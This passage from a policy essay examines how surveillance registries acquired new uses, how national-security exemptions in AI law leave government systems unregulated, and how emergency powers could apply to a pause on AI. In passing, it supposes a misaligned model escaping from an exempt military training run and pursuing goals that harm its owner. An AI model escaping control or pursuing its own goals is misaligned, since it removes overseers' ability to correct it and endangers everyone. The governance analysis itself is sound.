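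Congress removed the protection for individuals in March 1942. The Second War Powers Act let the Commerce Secretary pass on census answers for use in the war, and the Census Bureau had helped lobby for it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). In August 1943 the Secret Service asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C., while investigating reported threats against President Roosevelt. The bureau supplied information on 79 people within seven days, HeraldNet reports.

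The disclosure was legal, as Fordham Now notes, but the bureau long denied making it and had no record of the request. Scientific American's *Confirmed* describes how Anderson and Seltzer found the evidence among the papers of the Commerce Department's chief clerk. They published it in 2007, 64 years after the bureau disclosed the list.

### Pandemic apps in Singapore and Henan

Singapore's contact-tracing system, TraceTogether, had good technical safeguards. A phone app or small token used Bluetooth to record who had been near whom, encrypted the records on the user's device and deleted them after 25 days. In June 2020 the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the government would use the data only for contact tracing.

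On 4 January 2021, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) told Parliament that the police could obtain "any data" for a criminal investigation, including data from the contact-tracing app TraceTogether. The power came from the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC), which was older than the app. The next day, the minister Vivian Balakrishnan (2021) admitted in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." By then, 78% of residents had joined TraceTogether. Mothership (2021) reported that the government acknowledged its error on 8 January.

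The police gained access without any change in the law, because a minister's promise could not override an existing statute. An AI registry could easily have the same flaw, because prosecutors, tax authorities and intelligence agencies already have broad powers to demand records. Those powers could apply to the registry from its first day unless the law creating it excluded them.

Very few users left the programme over the disclosure. Balakrishnan's *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021) reports that only 1,155 of the programme's 4.9 million users had asked to leave by the end of April 2021. Many may have trusted the government, and others may have expected to need the app to enter shops and workplaces. Either way, fear of losing users would have done little to deter the government from allowing new uses of the data.

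China's health codes gave officials more power than TraceTogether did, because the codes also controlled where people could go. People needed a green code on their phones to enter public places, and a red code meant quarantine. In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to recover their money or protest, and in June many found that their codes had turned red.

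Investigators counted 1,317 depositors with red health codes, of whom 446 had already arrived in the city and 871 were elsewhere. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that two officials in the city's epidemic control centre made the decision and three other people carried it out. The senior of the two, Feng Xianbin, was also a leading member of the local Party commission for political and legal affairs, so the person who wanted fewer protesters had direct access to a system that could keep them away.

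Publicity corrected the abuse quickly, though not completely. In Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, one depositor said her family's codes turned green the day the press took up the story. Feng lost his posts, his deputy was demoted and the other three received demerits. The official announcement did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer details. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reported that more depositors were in a similar situation three weeks later.

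### Tax addresses and immigration enforcement

A recent American case tested a much stronger legal limit. After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of tax records, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing them with other agencies except under strict conditions. In 2025 the IRS agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS sent 47,289 addresses.

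The law allows the IRS to disclose a taxpayer's address for a non-tax criminal investigation, but the request must include the taxpayer's name and address, and the answer may go only to officers "personally and directly engaged" in the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes how the IRS handled these conditions. For most of the matches, its computers compared names and taxpayer numbers without checking the address ICE had supplied. The address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number, which stood in for a postcode. One ICE employee received all roughly 47,000 answers.

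In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington found that the agreement itself was probably lawful. The objectors argued that Congress never meant this clause to allow mass requests for addresses, but the judges would not add a restriction that was not in the text. In September the court upheld an order blocking the procedure the IRS had used to carry out the agreement. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review" (Raymond (2026), in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

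A detective with one suspect can meet the conditions that stopped the transfers in a few minutes, but an agency with 1.28 million names would find it very hard. A law on AI registries could use the same approach by requiring a named investigator, a particular case and a separate request for each record. That would leave ordinary investigations possible while making mass searches slow and expensive.

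The first court order came on 21 November 2025, after the IRS had sent the addresses to ICE. A judge in Massachusetts later barred ICE from using them, and the government appealed. The appeals court said unlawful disclosures would "likely be difficult or impossible to remedy", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. Because a court cannot make officials forget an address, a mistaken disclosure is harder to reverse than a mistaken shutdown, after which the company can restart its model. ICE is part of the Department of Homeland Security, whose secretary would hold the shutdown power under the AI Kill Switch Act.

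### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

Inspections can also acquire new uses, which is a problem for any treaty that would send foreign inspectors into data centres. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed experts and equipment from governments, especially the United States.

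In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* that American intelligence agencies had used the monitoring system of UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection commission, to spy on Iraq. UNSCOM watched Iraqi sites through remote cameras, which sent their pictures to Baghdad through radio relay stations. Some of the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and without UNSCOM's knowledge they had hidden antennas inside that could intercept Iraqi military communications.

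The two purposes were hard to separate even when UNSCOM did know. It ran its own eavesdropping operation because it suspected that the units protecting Saddam Hussein were also hiding weapons and documents. Information about those units' movements would help an inspector find a missile, but also a foreign government that wanted to overthrow Saddam.

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and never went back. Iraq did not admit their successors until November 2002, so the UN had no weapons inspectors of this kind there for almost four years. The spying was only part of the reason. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years and had stopped cooperating before the press reported the spying, and the bombing might have ended the inspections anyway. But Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spies, and the reports made that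 complaint much harder to dismiss.

The UN staffed its next inspectorate, UNMOVIC, with its own employees instead of borrowing inspectors from governments. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but should not expect any in return. An AI inspectorate would need at least as much distance from national agencies. An inspector looking for a banned training run in a Chinese data centre might also see how the building is protected and which military projects it serves. China would have a good reason to refuse entry if it expected that information to reach the US government, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese inspectors.

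### What AI registries would record

Proposals for controlling AI would create several kinds of record, and some are much more dangerous to individuals than others.

| Record | Whom or what it identifies | A tempting new use |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Machines, their owners and their locations | Helping a favoured firm, or choosing targets for sabotage |
| Cloud customer checks | Companies, and the people who own or pay for accounts | Tax, sanctions or immigration cases |
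| Incident reports | Models, companies and sometimes their staff | Lawsuits, prosecutions or revenge on whistleblowers |
| Lists of flagged users | Individuals and what they asked a model | Police files, border checks or refusal of other services |

A chip register mostly records machines, so its misuse would mainly harm companies. But the census maps helped the army intern people even though the maps named no one, and a small group of researchers could face a similar danger. If a register lists 64 advanced chips in one university department, an official can probably work out who uses them.

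Customer checks can turn a register of machines into a register of people. In a typical scheme, a cloud company confirms a new customer's identity, finds out who owns the business and keeps a record of how it pays. If the customer then uses enough computing to train a powerful model, the company reports this to the government. These checks are meant to stop someone who could not buy restricted chips from renting them.

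The American plan to check the identities of foreign cloud customers has already acquired a second purpose. An executive order of January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to propose the checks because foreign hackers were renting American servers. An order of October 2023 added reports on foreigners training large AI models, and Commerce proposed rules covering both in January 2024. This is a mild example, since the change was made openly, was arguably sensible and was subject to public comment, but it shows how natural a second use can seem once officials have planned the first.

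Registries would also grow as officials tried to make the checks work. Suppose the government requires a report on anyone who uses more than 1,000 chips at once. A customer can avoid this by renting 200 chips from each of six companies, and no single company will notice. To catch that customer, officials have to combine the companies' records, which makes them easier to search for any other purpose. The threshold would also have to fall as algorithms improve, so a list that began with a few large companies could eventually include start-ups, universities and private individuals.

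Lists of flagged users are the most dangerous of these records. An AI company that looks for people seeking help with biological weapons will also flag some novelists, students and worried parents, and its records may contain their private questions word for word. If an official could also have flagged users' accounts suspended, as the AI Kill Switch Act would allow after an incident, this would start to resemble what happened in Zhengzhou, where officials used a list of names from one system to restrict people through another.

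### Registries whose limits held

All these cases are well known because something went wrong. Registries that officials use properly for fifty years rarely make the news, so these cases cannot show how often registries go wrong. The limits on some other registries held, at least for a time, and those registries have some features in common.

Singapore's second attempt is one of them. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) sets out a law that restricted police use of contact-tracing data to seven categories of serious offence, such as murder and terrorism. It overrode any other written law, which closed the gap that Balakrishnan had missed. An official who misused the data could go to prison for two years. In April 2022 the home affairs minister said that the police had requested the data only once, for a murder in May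 2020 (Shanmugam (2022), in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*).

By February 2024 the government had shut the system down and deleted all the personal contact-tracing data except the records from that murder case, according to the ministry's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The police will keep those indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction. By the government's own account, then, the limit lasted for three years after a bad start. Australia went further and barred its police from contact-tracing data altogether, as the Singaporean opposition politician Sylvia Lim pointed out at the time.

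The US census offers a closer comparison, because it protected businesses' data better than ordinary people's. In the early 1900s, officials investigating large corporations wanted to read manufacturers' census returns. The Commerce Secretary ordered the census director to hand them over, the director refused, and the cabinet sided with the director. A 1909 law then barred using businesses' answers for anything except statistics. Ordinary people got only a proclamation from President Taft promising that the 1910 census had nothing to do with taxes, law enforcement or the army.

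During the First World War, officials used individuals' answers to the 1910 census to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. They argued that Taft's proclamation did not have the force of law (Anderson and Seltzer 2009, *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*). The proclamation and the Singaporean minister's promise a century later were both sincere, as far as anyone knows, but neither was legally binding.

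The wartime law of 1942 also exposed businesses' data, and in 1961 businesses lost a Supreme Court case over copies of census forms kept in their own files. Congress restored that protection the following year. According to Anderson, Congress did not remove most of the remaining authority to release individuals' answers until 1976. The law still did not stop the bureau from sharing totals, and in 2004 it emerged that the bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by postcode.

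Aviation offers an encouraging precedent for AI incident reporting. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and sends the part of the form that identifies the reporter back to that person. The aviation regulator has also agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity, and it has a strong reason not to, because pilots would stop reporting if it did. An AI incident scheme could also have one body collect reports and another enforce the rules, although a regulator that has to shut down a dangerous model needs to know whose model it is.

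A chip register probably has a good chance of keeping the limits on its use. It would list wealthy companies that know they are on it and can go to court, as American businesses did over the census. Most people on a list of flagged users would not know it existed, and few could afford a lawyer if they found out. Companies and legislators are therefore likely to protect the chip register better, even though it is the less dangerous of the two, unless they make a deliberate effort to do otherwise.

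Deletion would help the people on such a list most, because it does not depend on anyone objecting. After the war the Dutch authorities removed religion from both the census and the population register, so a later government could not look it up. Singapore could delete contacts after 25 days because they soon stopped being useful for tracing infections. AI investigators may need some records for much longer, since a model's dangerous behaviour might appear a year after its training. But they would mostly need the history of the model and the chips that trained it, and a company could keep that while deleting the names of users it had flagged by mistake.

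## How national-security exemptions leave governments outside the rules

A law can order a company to delete its list of flagged users, but an intelligence agency that already has a copy may be exempt. The main AI rules in Europe and the United States all contain exemptions for national security. These exemptions write into law the assumption that the danger comes from someone other than the overseer.

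### The two European exemptions

The EU's AI Act, one of the broadest AI laws in the world, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, so a private contractor building a system for an army is also exempt.

The exemption grew while the AI Act was being negotiated. The European Commission's original proposal excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes, according to ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022). The final text added national security, which extends the exemption to intelligence agencies. An amending law of July 2026 made 11 changes to the Act but left the exemption in Article 2(3) unchanged, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The same law gave the EU's AI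 Office new powers to evaluate and fine companies that provide general-purpose models, which widened the gap between those the Act covers and those it exempts.

The supplier and the agency first decide whether a system is exempt. The Commission and national authorities are supposed to check that decision, and the EU's top court has final authority. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the Act's exemption, Article 2(3), conflicts with that court's earlier decisions. In 2020 the court held that the national-security exception to EU law covers only what governments do themselves. EU law applies if a government makes private companies take part, for instance by storing customer data. A court could therefore narrow Article 2(3), but somebody would first have to learn about an exempt system and bring a case.

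The exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a system that also has civil uses is in principle covered by the Act. For example, a system used by both an intelligence agency and the police has to comply. Border surveillance is harder to classify, since a government can describe it as national security or as ordinary policing. The court distinguishes a serious threat that is present or foreseeable from the general and permanent risk of crime and disorder. Vogiatzoglou points out that a developer can hardly apply that test before selling a system.

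The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024, and countries outside Europe can also join. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from member states, and binds only the states that have ratified it. A state does not have to apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and it does not cover national defence. "Related to" is much looser than "exclusively", the word used in the EU's AI Act, so a state could easily exempt a system that serves both intelligence agencies and police.

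Each state judges for itself whether the AI convention's national-security exemption applies. Exempt activities must respect international human rights law, but the convention has no court of its own. People in Council of Europe member states can still complain to the European Court of Human Rights because, as Verfassungsblog notes, the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security. The United States signed the AI convention in 2024, but Americans would not have that option even if their country ratified it.

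### The US exemption

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) tells agencies to manage the risks of any AI that could have significant effects on people, and to stop using it if they cannot. Agencies that waive these safeguards must publicly justify the waiver, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. These requirements do not cover AI "when it is being used as a component of a National ...". OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also excludes such systems, and everything the intelligence agencies do, from the public list of federal AI uses.

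According to the National Law Review, the statute defines a national security system as one that processes classified information, involves intelligence or military command, or is critical to a military or intelligence mission. Executive branch officials decide what to classify, so an agency can sometimes exempt a system by putting classified information on it.

Some public commenters on an earlier version of OMB's rules warned that agencies might use a trivial national-security purpose to shield AI meant for policing or immigration, and asked OMB to cover mixed-use systems explicitly. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) records that OMB refused, saying that the law limits what counts as a national security system and that the president had ordered a separate memorandum with its own safeguards for such systems.

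The second of those reassurances is now much weaker. President Biden's memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, identified others as high-impact and set minimum safeguards, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). President Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI to be reliable and controllable, forbids its use for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders and agency heads responsible. It leaves the detailed rules to a policy due within 90 days. That policy does not appear to have been published by early December.

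Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, are more sympathetic to the new memorandum than EPIC, a privacy group. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in it, but warns that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, notes that testing will move from a civilian standards body into the national-security agencies. These agencies would then be testing systems they also want to use.

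The executive branch also decides which systems are exempt. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) requires each agency to keep an inventory of its own national security systems and make it available to the director of the NSA. A working group of officials will determine which systems in civilian agencies count as national security systems. The exemption depends on how an agency uses the AI, so the same language model can be covered by the rules in a benefits office and exempt at the CIA. It is unclear whether the rules cover a system that immigration officers and intelligence analysts share.

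Outsiders have little chance of contesting the answer. NSPM-11 creates no rights enforceable in court. People can still sue under the Constitution or a statute, but they usually have to show that the government has harmed them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not prove that anyone was listening to them. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's supply-chain label because Hegseth had announced it publicly.

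### How dangerous work could move into exempt agencies

National-security exemptions do fairly little harm if the main danger is a careless company, but much more if the most dangerous system belongs to an army or a spy agency. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would cover only commercial providers. Rules limited to companies could work as intended and still fail to prevent a catastrophe caused by a government's system.

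Strict rules for companies might push dangerous training runs into military projects, which are exempt from those rules. Suppose a regulator refuses to let a company train a very capable model because nobody can show that it would stay under control. The defence ministry, worried about falling behind a rival, offers to pay for the same training run on the same chips as an exclusively military project. The engineers and the risk of losing control are the same, but the regulator can no longer inspect the work. The company would have to comply with the civilian rules if it later sold the model to the public, but a misaligned model might have escaped months earlier.

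There isn't good evidence that this is happening yet, and there are reasons to doubt it will happen on a large scale soon. Security agencies may lack the money and skill to build such systems without industry, and Vogiatzoglou doubts that companies would profit from developing separate systems only for them. Nguyen describes the United States as dependent on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". As long as that is true, most military models will start as commercial ones, and rules for companies will apply to them early in their development.

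However, the dependence may not last. NSPM-11 allows agencies to develop AI internally where commercial products are unsuitable, and orders a plan for secure government computing facilities. As better algorithms make training cheaper, more agencies will be able to afford a dangerous model of their own. In Europe, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so companies have had less reason to avoid them than they will later.

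### How nuclear inspectors treat the recognised powers

Nuclear safeguards are the best-known example of an inspection system that treats governments unequally. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not secretly turning civilian uranium or plutonium into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries count as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes.

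The treaty does not require the five to accept any inspections. Each has volunteered some civilian sites, partly to answer complaints from countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The United States excludes sites with direct national-security significance and can withdraw a site from its list. The IAEA inspects only a handful of the American sites on offer. Its inspectors check the uranium accounts that the operator of a Japanese enrichment plant must keep, but they have no right to enter an American plant that makes parts for warheads.

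This arrangement has been fairly successful at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and there are nine today, although alliances and diplomacy deserve some of the credit. The treaty's inspections were designed to stop that spread, so it makes some sense for them to concentrate on countries that do not have the bomb.

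The same bargain would work much worse against misalignment risk because a misaligned model, unlike a warhead, could develop its own goals and harm its owner as well as everyone else. An AI treaty copied from the nuclear one might require close inspection of data centres in Brazil while exempting military ones in the United States and China, which are more likely to house the most capable systems. Such a treaty would do more to preserve those two countries' lead than to prevent a loss of control.

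One detail of the nuclear safeguards system is worth copying for AI chips. A country without nuclear weapons may take material out of normal safeguards for a permitted military use, such as fuelling a submarine, but it has to tell the IAEA how much. Similarly, a government could declare that 20,000 of its AI chips were in military data centres, and inspectors could account for all the others. They would not see what the military was doing with its chips, but they would have a rough upper limit on how much computing it could do.

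That limit would work only if the government declared everything. Before 1991, Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme partly at the nuclear complex where IAEA inspectors were checking its declared material. The agency later gained broader powers to look for undeclared work, but only in countries that agree to them.

### Governments' reasons, and oversight in secret

Governments exempt themselves partly because publishing the weaknesses of a military system would help an enemy. The EU also argues that national security is a matter for its member states and that international law is a better framework for regulating military AI (recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*).

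Deterrence is another reason for these exemptions. If an enemy knows that a civilian regulator can switch off a country's air defences, it can try to hack, bribe or deceive that regulator. NSPM-11 applies similar reasoning to suppliers, and directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's approval. The agencies must also be able to monitor and correct these systems. Because this gives them control of the off-switch, it is more important that someone else can check whether they would use it.

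NSPM-11 also criticises rival countries for using military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. Their behaviour is a reason to build capable systems, but it hardly justifies skipping tests of whether those systems obey their own commanders, because an army gains nothing from a weapon that pursues the wrong goal. But testing takes time, and a general who thinks a rival is three months ahead may skip it.

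Secrecy means that overseers need security clearances, but it doesn't justify having no overseers. The United States already has several kinds of classified oversight, with mixed results.

Congressional committees receive secret briefings, and members of Congress can also ask questions in public. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for human judgement. A single senator usually needs a committee's backing to compel an answer.

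Inspectors general work inside agencies and can read secret files. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. But presidents can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed more than a dozen in one night in January 2025. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. The defence secretary can also block some of the Pentagon inspector general's investigations on national-security grounds, although Congress must be told.

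The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, had approved all four of those flawed wiretap applications. It usually hears only from the government, so its judges depend on officials for the facts. From 2006 it also allowed the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. An ordinary appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not permit this, but only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked the programme's existence.

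Judges with security clearances could still help oversee an agency's AI system if they did not have to rely on the agency's description of it. An inspector with technical staff could test the model directly, and a cleared lawyer could argue against the agency in court. The judge would need the power to order the agency to stop using the system, and the inspector would need protection from being fired by the people they inspect.

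Domestic oversight cannot reassure a rival country, so governments that fear one another would also need a treaty binding the states themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better model than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it bans the weapons for every member and requires armies to declare their stocks and destroy them under inspection. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. Russia declared in 2017 that it had destroyed its own, but the following year Britain blamed it for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury.

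Inspectors are better at dealing with large stockpiles than with a small bottle of nerve agent. An AI treaty would probably have the same weakness. A determined inspector could probably find a military data centre with 100,000 chips, but not every copy of the model trained there.

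## What emergency powers show about a standing power to pause AI

A treaty can take years to negotiate, and a government that feared an AI catastrophe within months would want to act sooner. It could do so if its legislature had already created a power to pause AI development, for use only after someone declared that development too dangerous to continue. Governments have long experience with similar powers. Nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019, according to *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024).

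### The parts of an emergency power

An emergency power has five parts: who declares the emergency, what they must first determine to be true, what the declaration allows, who can end it, and when it lapses if nobody acts. Three famous examples differed in these parts.

| | Roman dictatorship | Germany, Article 48 (1919) | India (1975) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | A consul, who normally names someone else as dictator | The president | The president, on the prime minister's advice |
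| On what finding | A particular task, such as fighting a war | A serious threat to public security and order | War, external aggression or "internal disturbance" |
| What it unlocks | Command over the other magistrates | Decrees, use of the army, suspension of seven basic rights | Censorship and suspension of the right to enforce basic rights in court |
| Who can end it | The dictator, by resigning | A majority in parliament | The government |
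| When it lapses | After six months at most | Never | After two months, unless parliament approves it |

Rome's time limit on dictators held for about three centuries, and some dictators resigned early. But the limit depended on generals respecting it. Sulla took Rome with an army and became dictator with no time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

In Weimar Germany, parliament could cancel any emergency decree, but the president could dissolve parliament. When parliament voted down a set of economic decrees in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved it and issued a new version of the decrees. In 1932 he issued 66 emergency decrees, while parliament passed five laws. After the Reichstag fire of February 1933, he signed a decree suspending basic rights "until further notice", and it stayed in force until 1945.

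In India, a court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election on 12 June 1975, and a state of emergency began 13 days later. Her party had a large majority in parliament, which approved the emergency and so removed its only time limit. The government detained more than 100,000 people without trial and postponed the next election. Gandhi called one in 1977 and lost. The next parliament replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for declaring an emergency, required a two-thirds vote every six months to extend one, and let a simple majority of the lower house end one.

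South Korea has a similar rule, and it worked in December 2024. President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law late one evening, and parliament voted within three hours to lift it. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* also credits large crowds, parliamentary staff and hesitation among the security forces. The majority could use its power only because enough members managed to get into the building.

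### Whether emergencies cause democracies to decline

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), the source of the best-known statistical estimate, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a democracy normally had a 2% chance of starting to erode in a given year, a 75% increase would raise that chance to 3.5%.

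The researchers measured decline using experts' ratings of each country. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), an earlier summary of the research, counts 54 episodes and reports that the analysis controlled for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. The estimate was then 59%, so its exact size seems to depend on choices in the analysis.

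The bigger problem is reverse causation. A leader who already plans to seize power has good reason to declare an emergency, so emergencies and democratic decline would be correlated even if the legal powers made no difference. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, acknowledge that emergencies may be both a symptom and a cause of democratic decline. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) provides some evidence that decline can come first, finding that governments already weakening democracy were more likely to suspend commitments under human rights treaties.

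A crisis can also damage democracy through means other than emergency powers. The essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism does most of its harm this way, by building up the state's security apparatus and degrading politics.

Natural disasters offer a cleaner test, because a leader cannot cause an earthquake to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, used up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on how much extra power an emergency gives the government, then compared deaths in disasters that affected similar numbers of people. A score 0.1 higher was associated with about 8% more deaths (the coefficient on the logarithm of deaths was 0.807, and e^(0.807 × 0.1) ≈ 1.08).

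Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use the extra powers for their own purposes instead of to save lives. However, there were as many extra deaths whether or not a government had actually declared an emergency, so generous emergency provisions may simply be more common in badly governed countries.

Governments also break their own emergency rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, or about one in seven. Autocracies were the worse offenders in that study, but *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies.

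On this evidence, emergency powers probably speed up the decline of democracies whose leaders already want to weaken them. It is much less clear that they endanger a healthy democracy. But a power to pause AI might last long enough to pass from a healthy government to an unhealthy one.

### American emergencies and their yearly renewal

American presidents can renew their own emergency declarations, and they usually do. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the Act, the president has to announce an emergency publicly, and a sunset clause ends it after a year unless the president renews it, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

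Congress was supposed to be the main check. The Act originally let simple majorities in both houses end an emergency without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983, as *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains. The president can now veto a resolution ending an emergency, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 of the 100 senators. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

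The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations between 1979 and June 2026. Presidents had made or renewed 47 of them within the previous year, and 24 of those were more than a decade old. Most impose sanctions on foreign governments or individuals, so few Americans notice them. The oldest, over Iran, dates from November 1979. Another emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House renewed it late.

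Two of these old emergencies have already shaped AI policy. In one, Congress let the main export-control law expire under its sunset clause in 2001, but President George W. Bush declared an emergency, which gave him another legal basis for keeping the law's regulations in force. Congress passed a permanent law in 2018, and the Commerce Department used the current version of those regulations against Anthropic in June 2026.

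The other emergency dates from 2015 and concerns foreign hacking. It became a legal basis for the plan to check the identities of foreign cloud customers, and then for extending it to AI training without having to declare an emergency about AI.

Courts have been more willing to limit the powers that an emergency declaration gives than to decide whether an emergency exists. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used them to impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this law does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). By then the government had collected more than $130 billion from the tariffs. Within hours of the ruling, it imposed replacement tariffs under a different law, according to the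 Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The ruling did not end the trade emergency, which Trump renewed on 24 March.

A pause law could use this difference by stating exactly what a declaration permits. Judges could then enforce those terms even if they were reluctant to question the danger. Many American laws give judges much less to enforce. Diamond counts nearly 100 provisions that a president can use after declaring an emergency, with no meaningful further conditions.

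Diamond, who works for an environmental-law organisation, cites the January 2025 energy emergency as an example of a pretext. Trump declared that the country had too little energy, and officials used the declaration to keep coal plants open while the administration tried to block wind power. The government also halted construction of offshore wind farms on national-security grounds, but five courts blocked the halt. The halt is probably the closest American parallel to an AI pause, because the government stopped an industry's projects by citing a danger that outsiders could not easily check. The rulings suggest that judges will sometimes question such a claim, at least when companies have the money to sue.

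### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stronger time limit in 2004. A president could declare an emergency alone, but it would end within a week or two unless Congress approved it. A simple majority could extend it for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the vote, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%.

Emergencies tend to continue because renewing one is routine, while ending one takes effort. Under Ackerman's plan, supporters would need a larger majority for each renewal. By the seventh month, just over a fifth of the legislature could end the emergency by voting against renewal. South Africa has a milder version of this rule, which requires 60% for any extension after the first. Ackerman would also give opposition members a majority on the oversight committees, with access to secret information.

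One objection is that frightened legislators might reach even the highest threshold. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France's National Assembly voted by 551 to 6 to extend the state of emergency, which lasted almost two years. Ackerman would answer that dissent grows as the shock fades, so the later votes matter most. That is plausible in a free country, but a government that has jailed opposition members, as Gandhi's did, will find it easier to win 80% of the remaining votes.

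The government could also get around the rules by declaring a new emergency to restart the time limit, or by passing an ordinary law with a simple majority. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This is only a correlation, but it may mean that some leaders ignore approval requirements when they are harder to meet.

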